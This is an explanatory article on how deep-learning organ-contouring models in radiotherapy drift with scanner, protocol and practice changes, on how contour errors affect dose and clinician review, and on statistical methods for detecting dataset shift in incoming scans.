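The abstract describes strong ups and downs with an overall downward trend, but these gaps don't measure a steady decline, because the highest and lowest points would differ by chance even if the model's accuracy never changed. If the DSC has a standard deviation of 0.05 between patients and each point on the curve averages 50 patients, the 758 test patients give about 15 separate averages, each with a standard error of 0.007. The highest and lowest would then typically differ by about 0.025 through chance. On those assumptions, the prostate's gap is far too large to be chance, the rectum's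 is only slightly larger than expected, and the bladder's could be explained by chance.

The femoral heads are the most revealing row. They are bone, and bone contours barely moved in the experiments that changed reconstruction settings. A gap of 0.056 is therefore hard to blame on the scanner. A change in the reference contours could produce it easily, because the femur has no natural border where the "head" ends, and clinicians have to choose a slice at which to stop. If a new physician continues a few slices further down, so that the reference volume grows by 12%, a previously perfect outline drops to

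$$\mathrm{DSC} = \frac{2}{2 + 0.12} = 0.943,$$

a loss of 0.057 without any change in the image or the model.

This kind of disagreement is common. In *Comparison of Vendor-Pretrained and Custom-Trained Deep Learning Segmentation Models*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found it at MD Anderson, another Texas hospital. A commercial model's femoral head contours extended further down than the hospital's approved contours, and its rectum contours included the anal canal. A model of the same design trained on local patients followed the hospital's practice. Its average DSC across the prostate patients' organs was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the vendor's version.

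### What the Texas regression can separate

To find out what was behind the decline, Wang and colleagues fitted a multiple linear regression for each organ. In outline, such a model predicts the DSC of patient $i$ as

$$\mathrm{DSC}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{slice}_i + \beta_2\,\text{contrast}_i + \beta_3\,\text{spacer}_i + \beta_4\,\text{MRI}_i + \gamma_{\text{physician}(i)} + \varepsilon_i.$$

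Each coefficient estimates how much the score changes with one factor when the others stay the same. The factors reported as most important involve all three kinds of shift.

| Factor | Organs affected | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| CT slice thickness | Prostate, rectum | Acquisition |
| Intravenous contrast agent | Prostate, bladder | Acquisition |
| Hydrogel spacer | Prostate, rectum | Population |
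| Physician's contouring style | Prostate, rectum | Contouring practice |
| MRI-guided contouring | Prostate | Contouring practice |

The findings on slice thickness and contrast agent agree with the controlled experiments. Contrast agent plausibly affects bladder contouring because the kidneys pass its iodine into the bladder, where it brightens the urine on CT. MRI guidance affects the reference contour rather than the planning CT. MRI shows the edge of the prostate more clearly than CT, so a physician who uses it may draw a different outline on the same scan.

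The spacer is an absorbable gel that a doctor injects between the prostate and the rectum to push the rectum away from the high dose. Massachusetts General Hospital began using a transparent version in 2017 and an opaque one containing iodine in 2020, and used the scans to develop new contouring models. The Texas training data end well before both dates. The transparent gel looks much like soft tissue on CT, so a model trained without such scans may include it in the prostate or the rectum. The opaque version adds a bright object where scans without a spacer show a thin layer of fat. A model could work with one version and fail with the other, and the Texas analysis refers to several types of spacer.

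A factor can affect many patients' scores without causing a decline over the years, because its contribution to the trend is roughly its coefficient multiplied by the change in how often it occurs. As an invented example, if a spacer lowers the prostate's DSC by 0.05 and its use rises from 0% to 60% of patients, the average falls by 0.03. If contrast agent lowers the bladder's DSC by 0.02 but a steady 30% of patients receive it, the average doesn't change. That would explain how contrast could affect the bladder's scores while its average accuracy remained stable.

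The regression cannot fully separate the effects of factors that changed together. If spacers, MRI guidance and several new physicians all arrived within a few years, the data include few patients with one but not the others. If the other factors predict 90% of the variation in spacer use, the standard error of the spacer's coefficient is about three times as large as it would be if spacer use were unrelated to them. If the regression omits something else that changed in the same years, its effect also appears in the coefficients of the factors it changed with. A physician's "style" may partly reflect which patients that physician treats.

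The Texas study is therefore indirect evidence for a department replacing its scanner. It shows that a fixed model can lose accuracy over a decade, and that slice thickness and contrast were associated with part of the loss. Scanner model is not among the key factors it lists. The study also covers just one U-Net at one hospital, and that model was trained on far fewer patients than many commercial products.

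### A commercial tool in routine use

A commercial model in clinical use showed much less change. In *Longitudinal Performance Assessment of an AI-Based Auto-Segmentation Tool Using Statistical Process Control*, Hobbis, Chen and colleagues collected 215 chest and pelvis cases at Washington University in St. Louis from three months spaced six months apart, starting just after the tool entered service. The average DSC across 24 organs was 0.93, 0.94 and 0.94 in the three months. DSC differed significantly between months for four organs, although a 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm by chance per round of 24 tests.

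In St. Louis, the reference was the contour a physician approved after starting from the model's outline, so the DSC shows how much the physician changed and does not measure the same thing as the Texas scores. A poor outline scores a perfect 1 if the physician accepts it unedited, and if physicians come to trust the tool and edit less, the average rises while the model stays the same. The St. Louis data also cover only one year, while the Texas test covered eleven calendar years and its decline began only after about three.

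Slice thickness mattered again, mainly in the chest, where DSC differed significantly between 2 mm and 3 mm slices for six organs. In the pelvis, only one organ differed between 1.5 mm and 3 mm slices, although the change in thickness was larger. Departments often choose thinner slices for particular treatments, such as a high dose to a small lung tumour, so the patients in the two groups may also have differed. Hobbis and colleagues also examined scanner model, but their abstract gives no result for it. They used a control chart to find cases with unusually low agreement, and when they reviewed these cases, the causes included metal, disease and abnormal anatomy.

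### A prostate MRI model retested at its own hospital

Retesting a model at the hospital that supplied its training data removes some of the differences between sites. Fernandez-Quilez, Nordström and colleagues did this in *Revisiting prostate segmentation in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI)* with an nnU-Net that outlines the prostate. They trained it on scans of 163 men from one hospital and tested it on 41 others, then on 30 men whom the same hospital had scanned at a different time with a different protocol. The later protocol used larger pixels (0.6 mm instead of 0.5 mm), thicker slices (4.0 mm instead of 3.6 mm) and a wider field of view (19 cm instead of 16 cm). The later scans came from a Siemens scanner model already represented in the training data, so the main technical change was the protocol.

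The average DSC fell from 0.995 to 0.912, and the average volume error rose from almost nothing to 8%. The model also failed to outline the gland near its top and bottom. Fernandez-Quilez and colleagues conclude that a model needs retesting after a protocol change.

The conclusion is sensible, but the protocol is not a believable explanation for such a large fall. By the rule for spheres, a DSC of 0.995 on a 40 ml prostate means an error of less than 0.1 mm all round, on images with 0.5 mm pixels. No two experts agree that closely, so a model should not match one of them that well on patients outside its training data. The researchers say they kept training and test patients separate, which leaves the figure unexplained. If the true starting DSC was nearer 0.92, there was hardly any fall.

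The reference contours also changed. Two trainee and two experienced radiologists outlined the original scans, while a panel of five experienced radiologists outlined the later ones. Some of the lower agreement may therefore come from a change in how the reference contours were drawn. The missing outlines at the ends of the gland are better evidence that the model failed, because a difference in drawing style would not make it leave slices empty.

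The same model did worse at five other institutions, with average DSCs from 0.75 to 0.90. Fernandez-Quilez and colleagues found that it did better on scans that met PI-RADS, an international standard for prostate MRI whose recommendations include 3 mm slices. They argue that this also explains why it did better on Philips scanners than on Siemens ones. But the scans that met the standard and the Philips scans have the same average (0.862) and the same standard deviation, and these figures match the combined results from the two institutions with Philips scanners. The two groups are apparently the same 78 examinations, so we cannot tell from these data whether the standard, the manufacturer or something else about those two institutions made the difference.

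## What a worse contour does to the treatment, and whether review catches it

The optimiser, the part of the planning software that adjusts the beams, applies an organ's dose limit inside that organ's outline. The software then reports the dose inside the same outline as the organ's dose, so neither the limit nor the reported dose covers any part of the organ that the outline misses.

### How an outline error becomes a dose error

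Suppose a parotid gland (a salivary gland in front of the ear) touches the treated volume and extends 30 mm away from it. We can divide the gland into six layers of equal volume, each 5 mm thick. From the tumour side outwards, they receive 52, 40, 30, 22, 16 and 12 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose), an average of 28.7 Gy. A typical limit for the average is 26 Gy. Now suppose the model's outline misses one sixth of the gland.

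| Part missed | DSC | True average dose | Reported average dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer nearest the tumour | 0.91 | 28.7 Gy | 24.0 Gy |
| Layer furthest from the tumour | 0.91 | 28.7 Gy | 32.0 Gy |
| Top of the gland, across all six layers | 0.91 | 28.7 Gy | 28.7 Gy |

If the outline misses a share $f$ of the organ's volume, the error in the reported average is

$$D_{\text{reported}} - D_{\text{true}} = \frac{f}{1-f}\,\big(D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{missed}}\big).$$

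The DSC depends only on $f$, but the dose error also depends on where the missed part lies, and it is zero if that part receives the organ's average dose.

Missing the layer nearest the tumour also changes the plan. With the full outline, the gland's average dose would be above its limit, and the optimiser would reduce it where possible. With the short outline, the calculated average is 24 Gy, which is 2 Gy below the limit, so the optimiser may let the gland's dose rise to cover the tumour better. If the average rises to 26 Gy inside the short outline and 56 Gy in the missed layer, the whole gland receives an average of 31 Gy while the report shows 26 Gy. The spinal cord's limit applies to the highest dose at any point, so missing even a thin sliver can matter.

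Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, deliberately produced the same kind of misleading report. They entered wrong safety margins into an automated planning system for prostate cancer, using 3 mm all round instead of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere. The plans met their coverage goals in the volumes the software was given, but in the correct prostate volume, the dose reaching 98% of the target had a median of 56.2 Gy instead of 59.0 Gy, below the goal of 57 Gy.

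### What planning studies have measured

A planning study of 40 lung cancer patients, published in 2022, tested whether the usual contour scores predict dose errors. One network outlined the heart, lungs, main bronchi, oesophagus, spinal cord and trachea, and the researchers made a new plan for each patient from its contours. The contours were mediocre, with an average DSC of 0.82 and an average HD95 of 16.2 mm, but the dose measures differed by only 0.5 ± 1.5 Gy for small tumours at the edge of the lung and 1.5 ± 2.8 Gy for locally advanced ones. Both scores correlated only weakly with these differences, with average correlations in the two groups of -0.27 and -0.09 for DSC and 0.1 and 0.2 for HD95. The researchers concluded that staff need to correct only the contours of relevant organs close to the tumour or in the path of a beam, such as the heart and oesophagus in advanced disease.

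Buchner and colleagues report a similar result from HaN-Seg, a competition for head and neck contouring models, where geometric accuracy did not clearly correlate with whether plans met their dose goals. The link can be stronger for target outlines. *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy* found a moderate correlation (0.63) between the target's DSC and the change in how closely the high-dose region fitted the target. This makes sense because the optimiser shapes the dose around the whole surface of the target, whereas much of an organ's surface may lie where the dose hardly varies. Even so, in *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of deep learning based auto‐segmentation*, two breast cancer patients with the same target DSC had different changes in heart dose. The change was larger when more of the mismatch between the two target outlines overlapped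 the heart.

Bauer, Weinhold and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy*, tested uncorrected automatic contours on 25 head and neck patients in Basel. They replaced the clinicians' organ outlines with those of a commercial product, Limbus Contour, kept the target outlines and planning goals the same, and optimised each plan again. They measured the dose inside the clinicians' outlines, which avoids the misleading report in the parotid example. The average dose to each parotid gland changed by 0.1 Gy, with individual changes between -3.3 and +4.3 Gy. The oncologists who reviewed the plans found them all acceptable.

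In one patient, however, the highest dose to the spinal cord rose from 34.6 to 45.0 Gy, even though the clinician had drawn the cord only 1 to 2 mm wider than the model had. The plan still met the 50 Gy limit, and the next-largest rise was 3.0 Gy. Four oncologists had rated the model's contours from 1 to 6 (best) and found almost nothing wrong with the spinal cord. It had the highest average rating of any organ, and no patient's average was below 5.8.

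The study's published organ doses cover only the parotid and submandibular glands, the mandible and the spinal cord. They leave out the larynx, whose contours received the lowest average rating, and the swallowing muscles of the throat, which had the worst single case. Two of the researchers worked for the vendor.

The dose to small organs can change much more. *Dosimetric impact of contour editing on CT and MRI deep‐learning autosegmentation* compared automatic and expert contours in the brain region by the dose to the hottest 1% of each organ. With models that used MRI, this dose differed on average by 9 to 20% for the optic nerves and by 25 to 143% for the lacrimal (tear) glands, depending on the version of the contours. For most other organs, it differed by 1 to 12%. In *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk*, the brainstem dose differed by 4.5 Gy between manual and automatic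 contours, partly because they placed the border between brainstem and spinal cord differently.

The way a study measures dose can also hide a contour error. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) first kept each plan fixed and recalculated the doses for different contours. With one oncologist's edited contours, 20.7% of the rectum appeared to receive at least 65 Gy, compared with 12.9% with the reference contours. They then made a new plan for each set of contours, and every plan met the hospital's criteria. But they apparently scored each new plan on the contours it was made from. The result therefore shows that planners could meet the criteria for those contours, but it is weak evidence of the dose to the true organ.

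These studies compared automatic and human contours on whatever scans the patients had, and none was designed to test acquisition shift. No published study appears to follow a scanner or protocol change through a contouring model to the dose. The closest experiments changed the reconstruction kernel, but they examined how the resulting changes in HU affected the dose calculation. *Radiation dosimetry changes in radiotherapy treatment plans for adult patients* applied each patient's original plan to images made with other kernels, without recalibrating the planning system. *Impact of computed tomography (CT) reconstruction kernels on radiotherapy dose calculation* made a similar comparison for photon, electron and proton plans.

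For now, the effect of a scanner change on treatment has to be inferred from separate experiments. Changes in reconstruction barely moved bone contours but considerably moved those of the optic nerves, whose dose is also among the most sensitive to the outline. Harm from a new scanner would therefore probably be concentrated in a few small organs close to the target, and an average over all organs could easily miss it.

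### How far reviewers correct what they are given

The main safeguard against all of these errors is the clinician's review of the contours. Its main weakness is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of computer-aided diagnosis in which clinicians changed a correct decision to match the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. However, choosing a category for a mammogram is a different task from correcting a contour, and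 the experimenters had made up the suggestions.

*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on contours directly. Thirteen physicians corrected target outlines on cone-beam CT scans of bladder cancer patients. Each physician received outlines of the same target from different algorithms in different sessions, without knowing which algorithm had produced them. The researchers selected 13 patches of the target surface where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm, and used nearby landmarks to establish the surface's true position.

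The algorithm that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards in 151 of 169 comparisons. On average, about 70% of the original error remained:

$$e_{\text{after}} \approx 0.70\; e_{\text{before}}.$$

The best physician removed 57% of the error, while another removed essentially none. Those with more than two years of contouring experience did somewhat better than the least experienced. Combining all the physicians' corrections into one consensus contour still left about 62% of the error, because they had all started from the same wrong outline. A second reviewer who starts from the same outline may therefore add less protection than a department expects.

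Margins around the target limited the underdosing. With a 3 mm margin, 38% of the volumes that the worse algorithm had wrongly left out were underdosed before correction. After correction, 23% of the volumes still left out were underdosed with a 3 mm margin, and 8% with a 7 mm margin. Organs at risk often have no such margin, and Bauer and colleagues used none.

The 70% figure may not apply to organs at risk on a planning CT. The target in this study doesn't always follow a visible border, cone-beam images are harder to read, and the algorithms transferred an earlier outline to a new scan instead of drawing one from scratch. The researchers also chose patches with large errors. However, the two algorithms typically differed by only 1.8 mm on the rest of the target surface, and about 75% of that difference remained after correction.

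Arjmandi and colleagues found a similar pattern on ordinary planning CTs. Two experienced oncologists drew contours for prostate patients by hand and, at least two months later, edited Limbus contours for the same patients. The reference was a consensus contour drawn by three experts.

| DSC | Prostate target | Rectum |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two oncologists, manual | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Between the two oncologists, edited | 0.89 | 0.90 |
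| With the reference, manual | 0.85 and 0.83 | 0.84 and 0.86 |
| With the reference, edited | 0.81 and 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.86 |

When the oncologists edited the model's outlines instead of drawing their own, they agreed more with each other, but their prostate contours were further from the reference. The model's unedited prostate contours had a DSC of only 0.74, and editing improved them, but not enough to match the manual ones. For the bladder and femoral heads, the edited contours were about as accurate as the manual ones or slightly better. Better agreement between clinicians is therefore poor evidence that a contouring model has made their outlines more accurate.

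*Generalizability, robustness, and correction bias of segmentations of thoracic organs at risk*, a 2025 study from Maastricht, reports that expert corrections were significantly biased towards the model's original outline. The researchers compared corrections that started from two different nnU-Net set-ups. The corrected contours had an average DSC of 0.93 with each other, from 0.88 for the trachea to 0.98 for the heart. Two manual outlines might agree no better, so these figures alone don't prove bias, but the researchers also compared the corrections with fully manual contours. They recommend testing models only on contours that experts have drawn by hand. When the reference is a corrected contour, a model's score partly reflects its own influence on that reference, which is a problem for any department that uses its approved contours to test or retrain a model.

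*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* found no clear bias when four oncologists judged whether manual and edited contours of the male pelvis were acceptable. They accepted only the edited contour in eight of 96 pairs and only the manual one in four, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39). But accepting or rejecting a contour is a coarse test, because an outline can be 2 mm off and still be acceptable.

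### Whether checking every contour is enough

Review probably catches gross failures, because a professional checks every contour and a femur outline that is 80 mm out of place is obvious even without special training. The physicians in the bladder study also noticed some of the difference in quality between the two algorithms' outlines, since they made larger changes to the worse one in 119 of 169 comparisons. But their corrections were no more successful where the algorithms disagreed by more than 7 mm than where they disagreed by less, so a local error can be fairly large without being obvious.

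Later checks are unlikely to catch what the first reviewer misses. Court and colleagues asked five physicists to review 20 automated plans, four of which had the wrong margins. Two physicists didn't comment on the margins. The other three caught every wrong margin but also flagged 37%, 69% and 87% of the correct ones, which suggests they could not reliably see a difference of a few millimetres even when they looked. The study involved one hospital and tested data-entry errors, so it is only indirect evidence about contours.

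Arjmandi and colleagues also defend reviewers by suggesting that clinicians may knowingly accept an imperfect outline because they judge it good enough and want to spend their time elsewhere. The small dose differences in the lung and Basel studies suggest that this judgement is often sound. But it relies on experience with the model's usual errors, and a new scanner may change those errors.

A small error matters more if it occurs in the same direction in every patient. In the parotid example, suppose a new reconstruction kernel makes the model stop 1 mm short on the tumour side. The DSC would still be 0.98, but the reported average dose would be 0.8 Gy too low. If reviewers left 70% of the error, as in the bladder study, the reported dose would still be about 0.6 Gy too low. In one patient, that is well within the variation between clinicians. But in conventional treatment, the same outline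 usually guides every session, so the error does not average out over the course, and it recurs in later patients.

A clinician who reviews one patient at a time is unlikely to notice such a pattern. It could show up in a record of corrections over many patients, but the same bias would make it look smaller there. If reviewers remove only 30% of a 1 mm error, their edits show a change of 0.3 mm.

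## Detecting a change from the incoming scans and their metadata

A department can compare incoming scans with earlier ones straight away, whereas a record of corrections depends on someone editing contours first. Staff can look for single out-of-distribution scans or for a shift in the incoming scans as a whole. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) point out in *CheXstray* that the two call for different responses. Staff can set one unusual scan aside, but a wider shift may mean retesting the model or taking it out of use.

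### Rules on the scan's header

Scanners save CT images as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. Each file has a header that lists the scanner and its settings. The simplest way to detect a change is to compare each new header with a list of approved values, copied from the scans on which the department tested its contouring model. A value that isn't on the list triggers an alert. The values below are examples.

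| Header field | Approved value | What an alert could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer and model | Scanner used in commissioning | New scanner |
| Software version | Version used in commissioning | Update that may affect reconstruction |
| Reconstruction kernel | Qr43 | Sharper or smoother images |
| Slice thickness | 2 to 3 mm | Different protocol |
| Tube voltage | 120 kV | Different HU for bone and iodine |
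| Contrast agent | Empty | Brighter blood |

*RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) recommends similar checks for radiology, covering the type of scan, the body part, the acquisition settings and contrast agent. It suggests running them on one platform for the whole hospital, because building them separately for every AI product would be expensive. Radiotherapy could use the same checks. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors contours at a hospital in Eindhoven. The system did not check the scans for shifts, and the hospital had no way to stop staff from using a contouring model outside its intended use. A rule that checks the scan header could at least warn them.

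Rules for single scans miss a change in the mix of permitted scans. For this, Soin and colleagues use a chi-square test, which compares the observed number of scans in each category, $O_i$, with the number expected from the old mix, $E_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

Suppose 30% of a department's earlier scans used contrast agent. Among 30 new scans, we would expect nine with contrast and 21 without. If 14 have contrast, $\chi^2 = 25/9 + 25/21 = 3.97$, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 13, the difference would not be significant.

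Headers also have gaps and errors. The contrast field may be empty even though the patient had an injection, and a correct entry doesn't show how much iodine had reached the heart by the time of the scan. Kernel names differ between manufacturers, so a rule written for Siemens kernels won't work on a GE scanner. The strength of iterative reconstruction may appear only in a manufacturer-specific field. A recalibration can change the images without changing any header field. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) notes that monitoring metadata can detect only shifts in the attributes the metadata records.

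A rule can also raise an alert for a change that doesn't matter. A software update that doesn't change reconstruction triggers the same rule as one that replaces the reconstruction method. Staff who see many such alerts may stop investigating them.

### Noise and brightness

Measurements on the images can catch some of what headers miss. Jin and colleagues calculated two simple ones. The first is the average brightness $h$ inside the heart, compared with its average over $n$ ordinary scans:

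$$X_{\text{intensity}} = h - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i.$$

For the second, a median filter replaces each voxel with the middle value of its immediate neighbourhood, which removes most of the noise. The average squared difference between the original image $I$ and the filtered image $\tilde I$ then estimates how much noise there was:

$$X_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (I_j - \tilde I_j)^2,$$

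where $N$ is the number of voxels. If the filter removes nearly all the noise, a rise from 8 to 16 HU increases this value from about 64 to 256. The filter also removes small vessels and blurs sharp corners, so the value depends partly on anatomy and is only comparable between scans of the same body region.

Contrast agent raises the first measurement, while a lower tube current or a sharper kernel mainly raises the second.

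Brightness in a fixed organ such as the heart is hard to measure in a new patient because there is no approved contour yet. The software can use the contouring model's own outline, but if the model has missed half the heart, the average brightness comes partly from the wrong tissue. The measurement is therefore least reliable when the model has failed.

Jin and colleagues tested their measurements on radiotherapy scans. None of the other detectors described below has a clear test on such scans.

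### Distance from the reference scans

A histogram, which counts the voxels in each range of brightness, describes an image more fully than an average does. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, turned each scan into a histogram $e(x)$ and scored a new scan by its distance from the most similar training scan:

$$S(x) = \min_i \lVert e(x) - e(x_i) \rVert.$$

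A neural network can supply the list of numbers instead. An autoencoder, such as the one Jin and colleagues trained, learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. The contouring model also produces such numbers, called features, and researchers often take them from its bottleneck, the low-resolution layer between the encoder and the decoder.

The most common score for such features is the Mahalanobis distance. For a scan with features $z$, and reference scans with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

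$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For example, patient width and image noise might have a correlation of 0.9, because wider patients usually produce noisier images. A patient whose width and noise are both one standard deviation above average then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. A patient with the same noise but a width one standard deviation below average has a distance of 4.5. Each value is ordinary by itself, but the combination of a narrow patient and a noisy scan suggests that the scan settings have changed.

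Estimating the covariance matrix takes many scans. With 256 features, the matrix has 32,896 separate entries, and the formula can't be used if there are fewer reference scans than features. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2023) therefore first applied principal component analysis, which keeps the few combinations of features that vary most. The method detected problem images well for a model that outlines the liver on MRI.

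*Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to four liver models, including an nnU-Net trained on 2,840 CT scans and tested on 248. Reducing the features this way worked better than the usual method of averaging neighbouring values. Without this reduction, the distance to the $k$-th nearest training scan worked far better than the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance suits features that form a single bell-shaped cloud, but the features of contouring models may not form one.

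Their interest came from radiotherapy. They describe an earlier liver model whose contours were acceptable in 96% of test scans. It failed on two patients, one with fluid in the abdomen and one with a stent, and the training scans had included no examples of either.

Changes of scanner are harder to detect. Vasiliuk and colleagues tested detectors on chest CT and brain MRI from public collections, setting each detector to accept 95% of ordinary scans. They then measured the share of abnormal scans that each detector also accepted, so 0% is perfect and 95% is no better than guessing.

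| Abnormal scans | Histogram | Contouring network's features | Volume of the model's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT instead of chest | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Abdominal CT instead of chest | 51% | 13% | 84% |
| Chest CT from other scanners | 88% | 89% | 86% |
| Brain MRI from other scanners | 0% | 0% | 74% |

On CT, even the best of nine detectors failed to flag 73% of the scans from other scanners. The Hounsfield scale, which MRI lacks, probably explains part of the difference between the CT and MRI results. The reference collection also came from several hospitals and manufacturers, so scans from one more scanner may not have stood out. A change might be easier to detect in a department with one scanner and one protocol, because its reference scans vary less. Vasiliuk and colleagues also caution that their collections may differ in more ways than the one they name.

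### Comparing groups of scans

A shift too small to make any single scan look unusual may still show up in a group. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two groups on one measurement, such as noise. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(v)$ be the share of reference scans with a value of at most $v$, and $F_{\text{new}}(v)$ the same share for the new scans. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D_{\text{KS}} = \sup_v \left| F_{\text{ref}}(v) - F_{\text{new}}(v) \right|.$$

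With $n$ reference scans and $m$ new ones, the result is significant at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about

$$1.36\,\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

For 200 reference scans and 30 new ones, the threshold is 0.27. If the department makes five scans a week, collecting the 30 takes six weeks, whereas a header rule would trigger an alert on the first new scan. The table shows how the threshold falls as new scans accumulate. The last column assumes that the measurement follows a normal distribution and that only its average has changed.

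| New scans | Time at five a week | Gap needed | Equivalent shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 weeks | 0.44 | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 30 | 6 weeks | 0.27 | 0.7 standard deviations |
| 100 | 20 weeks | 0.17 | 0.4 standard deviations |
| 250 | 50 weeks | 0.13 | 0.3 standard deviations |

If noise varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1.5 HU, 30 scans are enough to detect a rise of about 1 HU, although the test would miss some rises of that size. This calculation assumes that every new patient goes to the new scanner. If the old scanner stays in use, about eight of the 30 scans would have to come from the new one before the test could detect the change, even if the new scanner's images looked completely different.

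Testing many features raises the number of false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so 32 features would each need a p-value below 0.0016. In the example, that increases the required gap from 0.27 to 0.37.

The maximum mean discrepancy tests all the features together. It uses a similarity function such as $\kappa(z,z') = \exp(-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/\sigma)$, which is 1 for identical scans and close to 0 for very different ones. For $n$ reference scans $z_i$ and $m$ new scans $z'_i$, the estimate is

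$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\kappa(z_i,z_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\kappa(z'_i,z'_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(z_i,z'_j).$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the third is twice the average similarity between them. If both groups come from the same distribution, the terms roughly cancel. The software obtains a p-value by shuffling the scans between the two groups many times and counting how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

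### How many scans the tests need

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these tests on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, altered in ten ways. The best method applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to the image classifier's class probabilities.

| Test images | All shifts detected | Large shifts | Small shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47% | 78% | 14% |
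| 500 | 65% | 92% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 100% | 54% |

Slight added noise was the hardest alteration to detect, and it was also the one most like a small cut in tube current. The test detected the noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

Detecting drift in medical images also takes large samples. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Canada. Their test combined features from an autoencoder with the outputs of a diagnostic model, and they gradually added more men to the test group. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, but with 4,000 the test became significant once the added men made up 40% of the group. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the test, but it took 30% for patients over 65, and the researchers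 could not explain the difference.

Soin and colleagues built a monitor for chest X-rays that combines header fields, autoencoder features and the diagnostic model's outputs into one score. Each day, it compares the last 30 days of scans with a reference set, giving more weight to measurements that were associated with poor accuracy in earlier labelled data. To simulate a faulty header filter, they let side-view X-rays reach a model trained only on front views. The model's AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and to about 0.75 when only side views remained. The monitor's score dropped both times. These changes to the images were much larger than those a new reconstruction kernel causes, and the monitor has not been tried on CT or contouring.

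A radiotherapy department has far fewer scans than these monitors require. At five scans a week, it would take almost two years to collect 500 and 15 years to collect 4,000. Soin and colleagues skip any 30-day window with fewer than 150 examinations, and at that rate the department would have about 21. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated 100 images a day, and its CT experiment only had to separate axial slices from other views.

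Thirty scans may contain 3,000 slices, but counting slices instead of patients doesn't solve the problem of having few scans. Slices from one patient share the same anatomy and settings, so a test that treats them as independent will raise too many false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided this with mammograms by always keeping the four images of one examination together.

### Identifying the kind of shift

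Once a test has found a shift, staff need to know what caused it. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method that distinguishes a change in how common a disease is from a change in the images. It first compares the diagnostic model's outputs and the image features with those of a reference set. If either differs, it estimates the new disease rate from the outputs, resamples the reference set to match that rate, and repeats the comparison. If the features no longer differ, the disease rate explains the shift. If they still differ, the images have changed, and the outputs show whether the disease rate has changed as well.

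The method was tested on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. With 500 test images, or 250 examinations for mammography, it correctly identified changes caused by equipment or image source 89% of the time on average. When the disease rate had also changed, it needed about 1,000 images to reach 85%.

With 250 mammography examinations, the diagnostic model's outputs revealed only 25% of scanner shifts, while features from trained image networks revealed at least 80%. Rabanser and colleagues had found that outputs worked best, but many of their alterations affected what the classifier had to recognise, whereas a scanner change may be obvious in the image and hardly affect the diagnosis. Networks trained without labels worked best, including one trained only on ordinary photographs, so a hospital might not have to train its own.

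Disease rates matter little for contouring because nearly every patient has the organs that the model outlines. The main question is whether image acquisition or the patient population has changed, and this method can't tell the two apart. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding metadata to distinguish them. A department that runs its old and new scanners side by side could also compare scans from both over the same weeks. If the features change only on the new scanner, the equipment is the more likely cause, unless the department sends different patients to each machine.

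### When a detected shift does no harm

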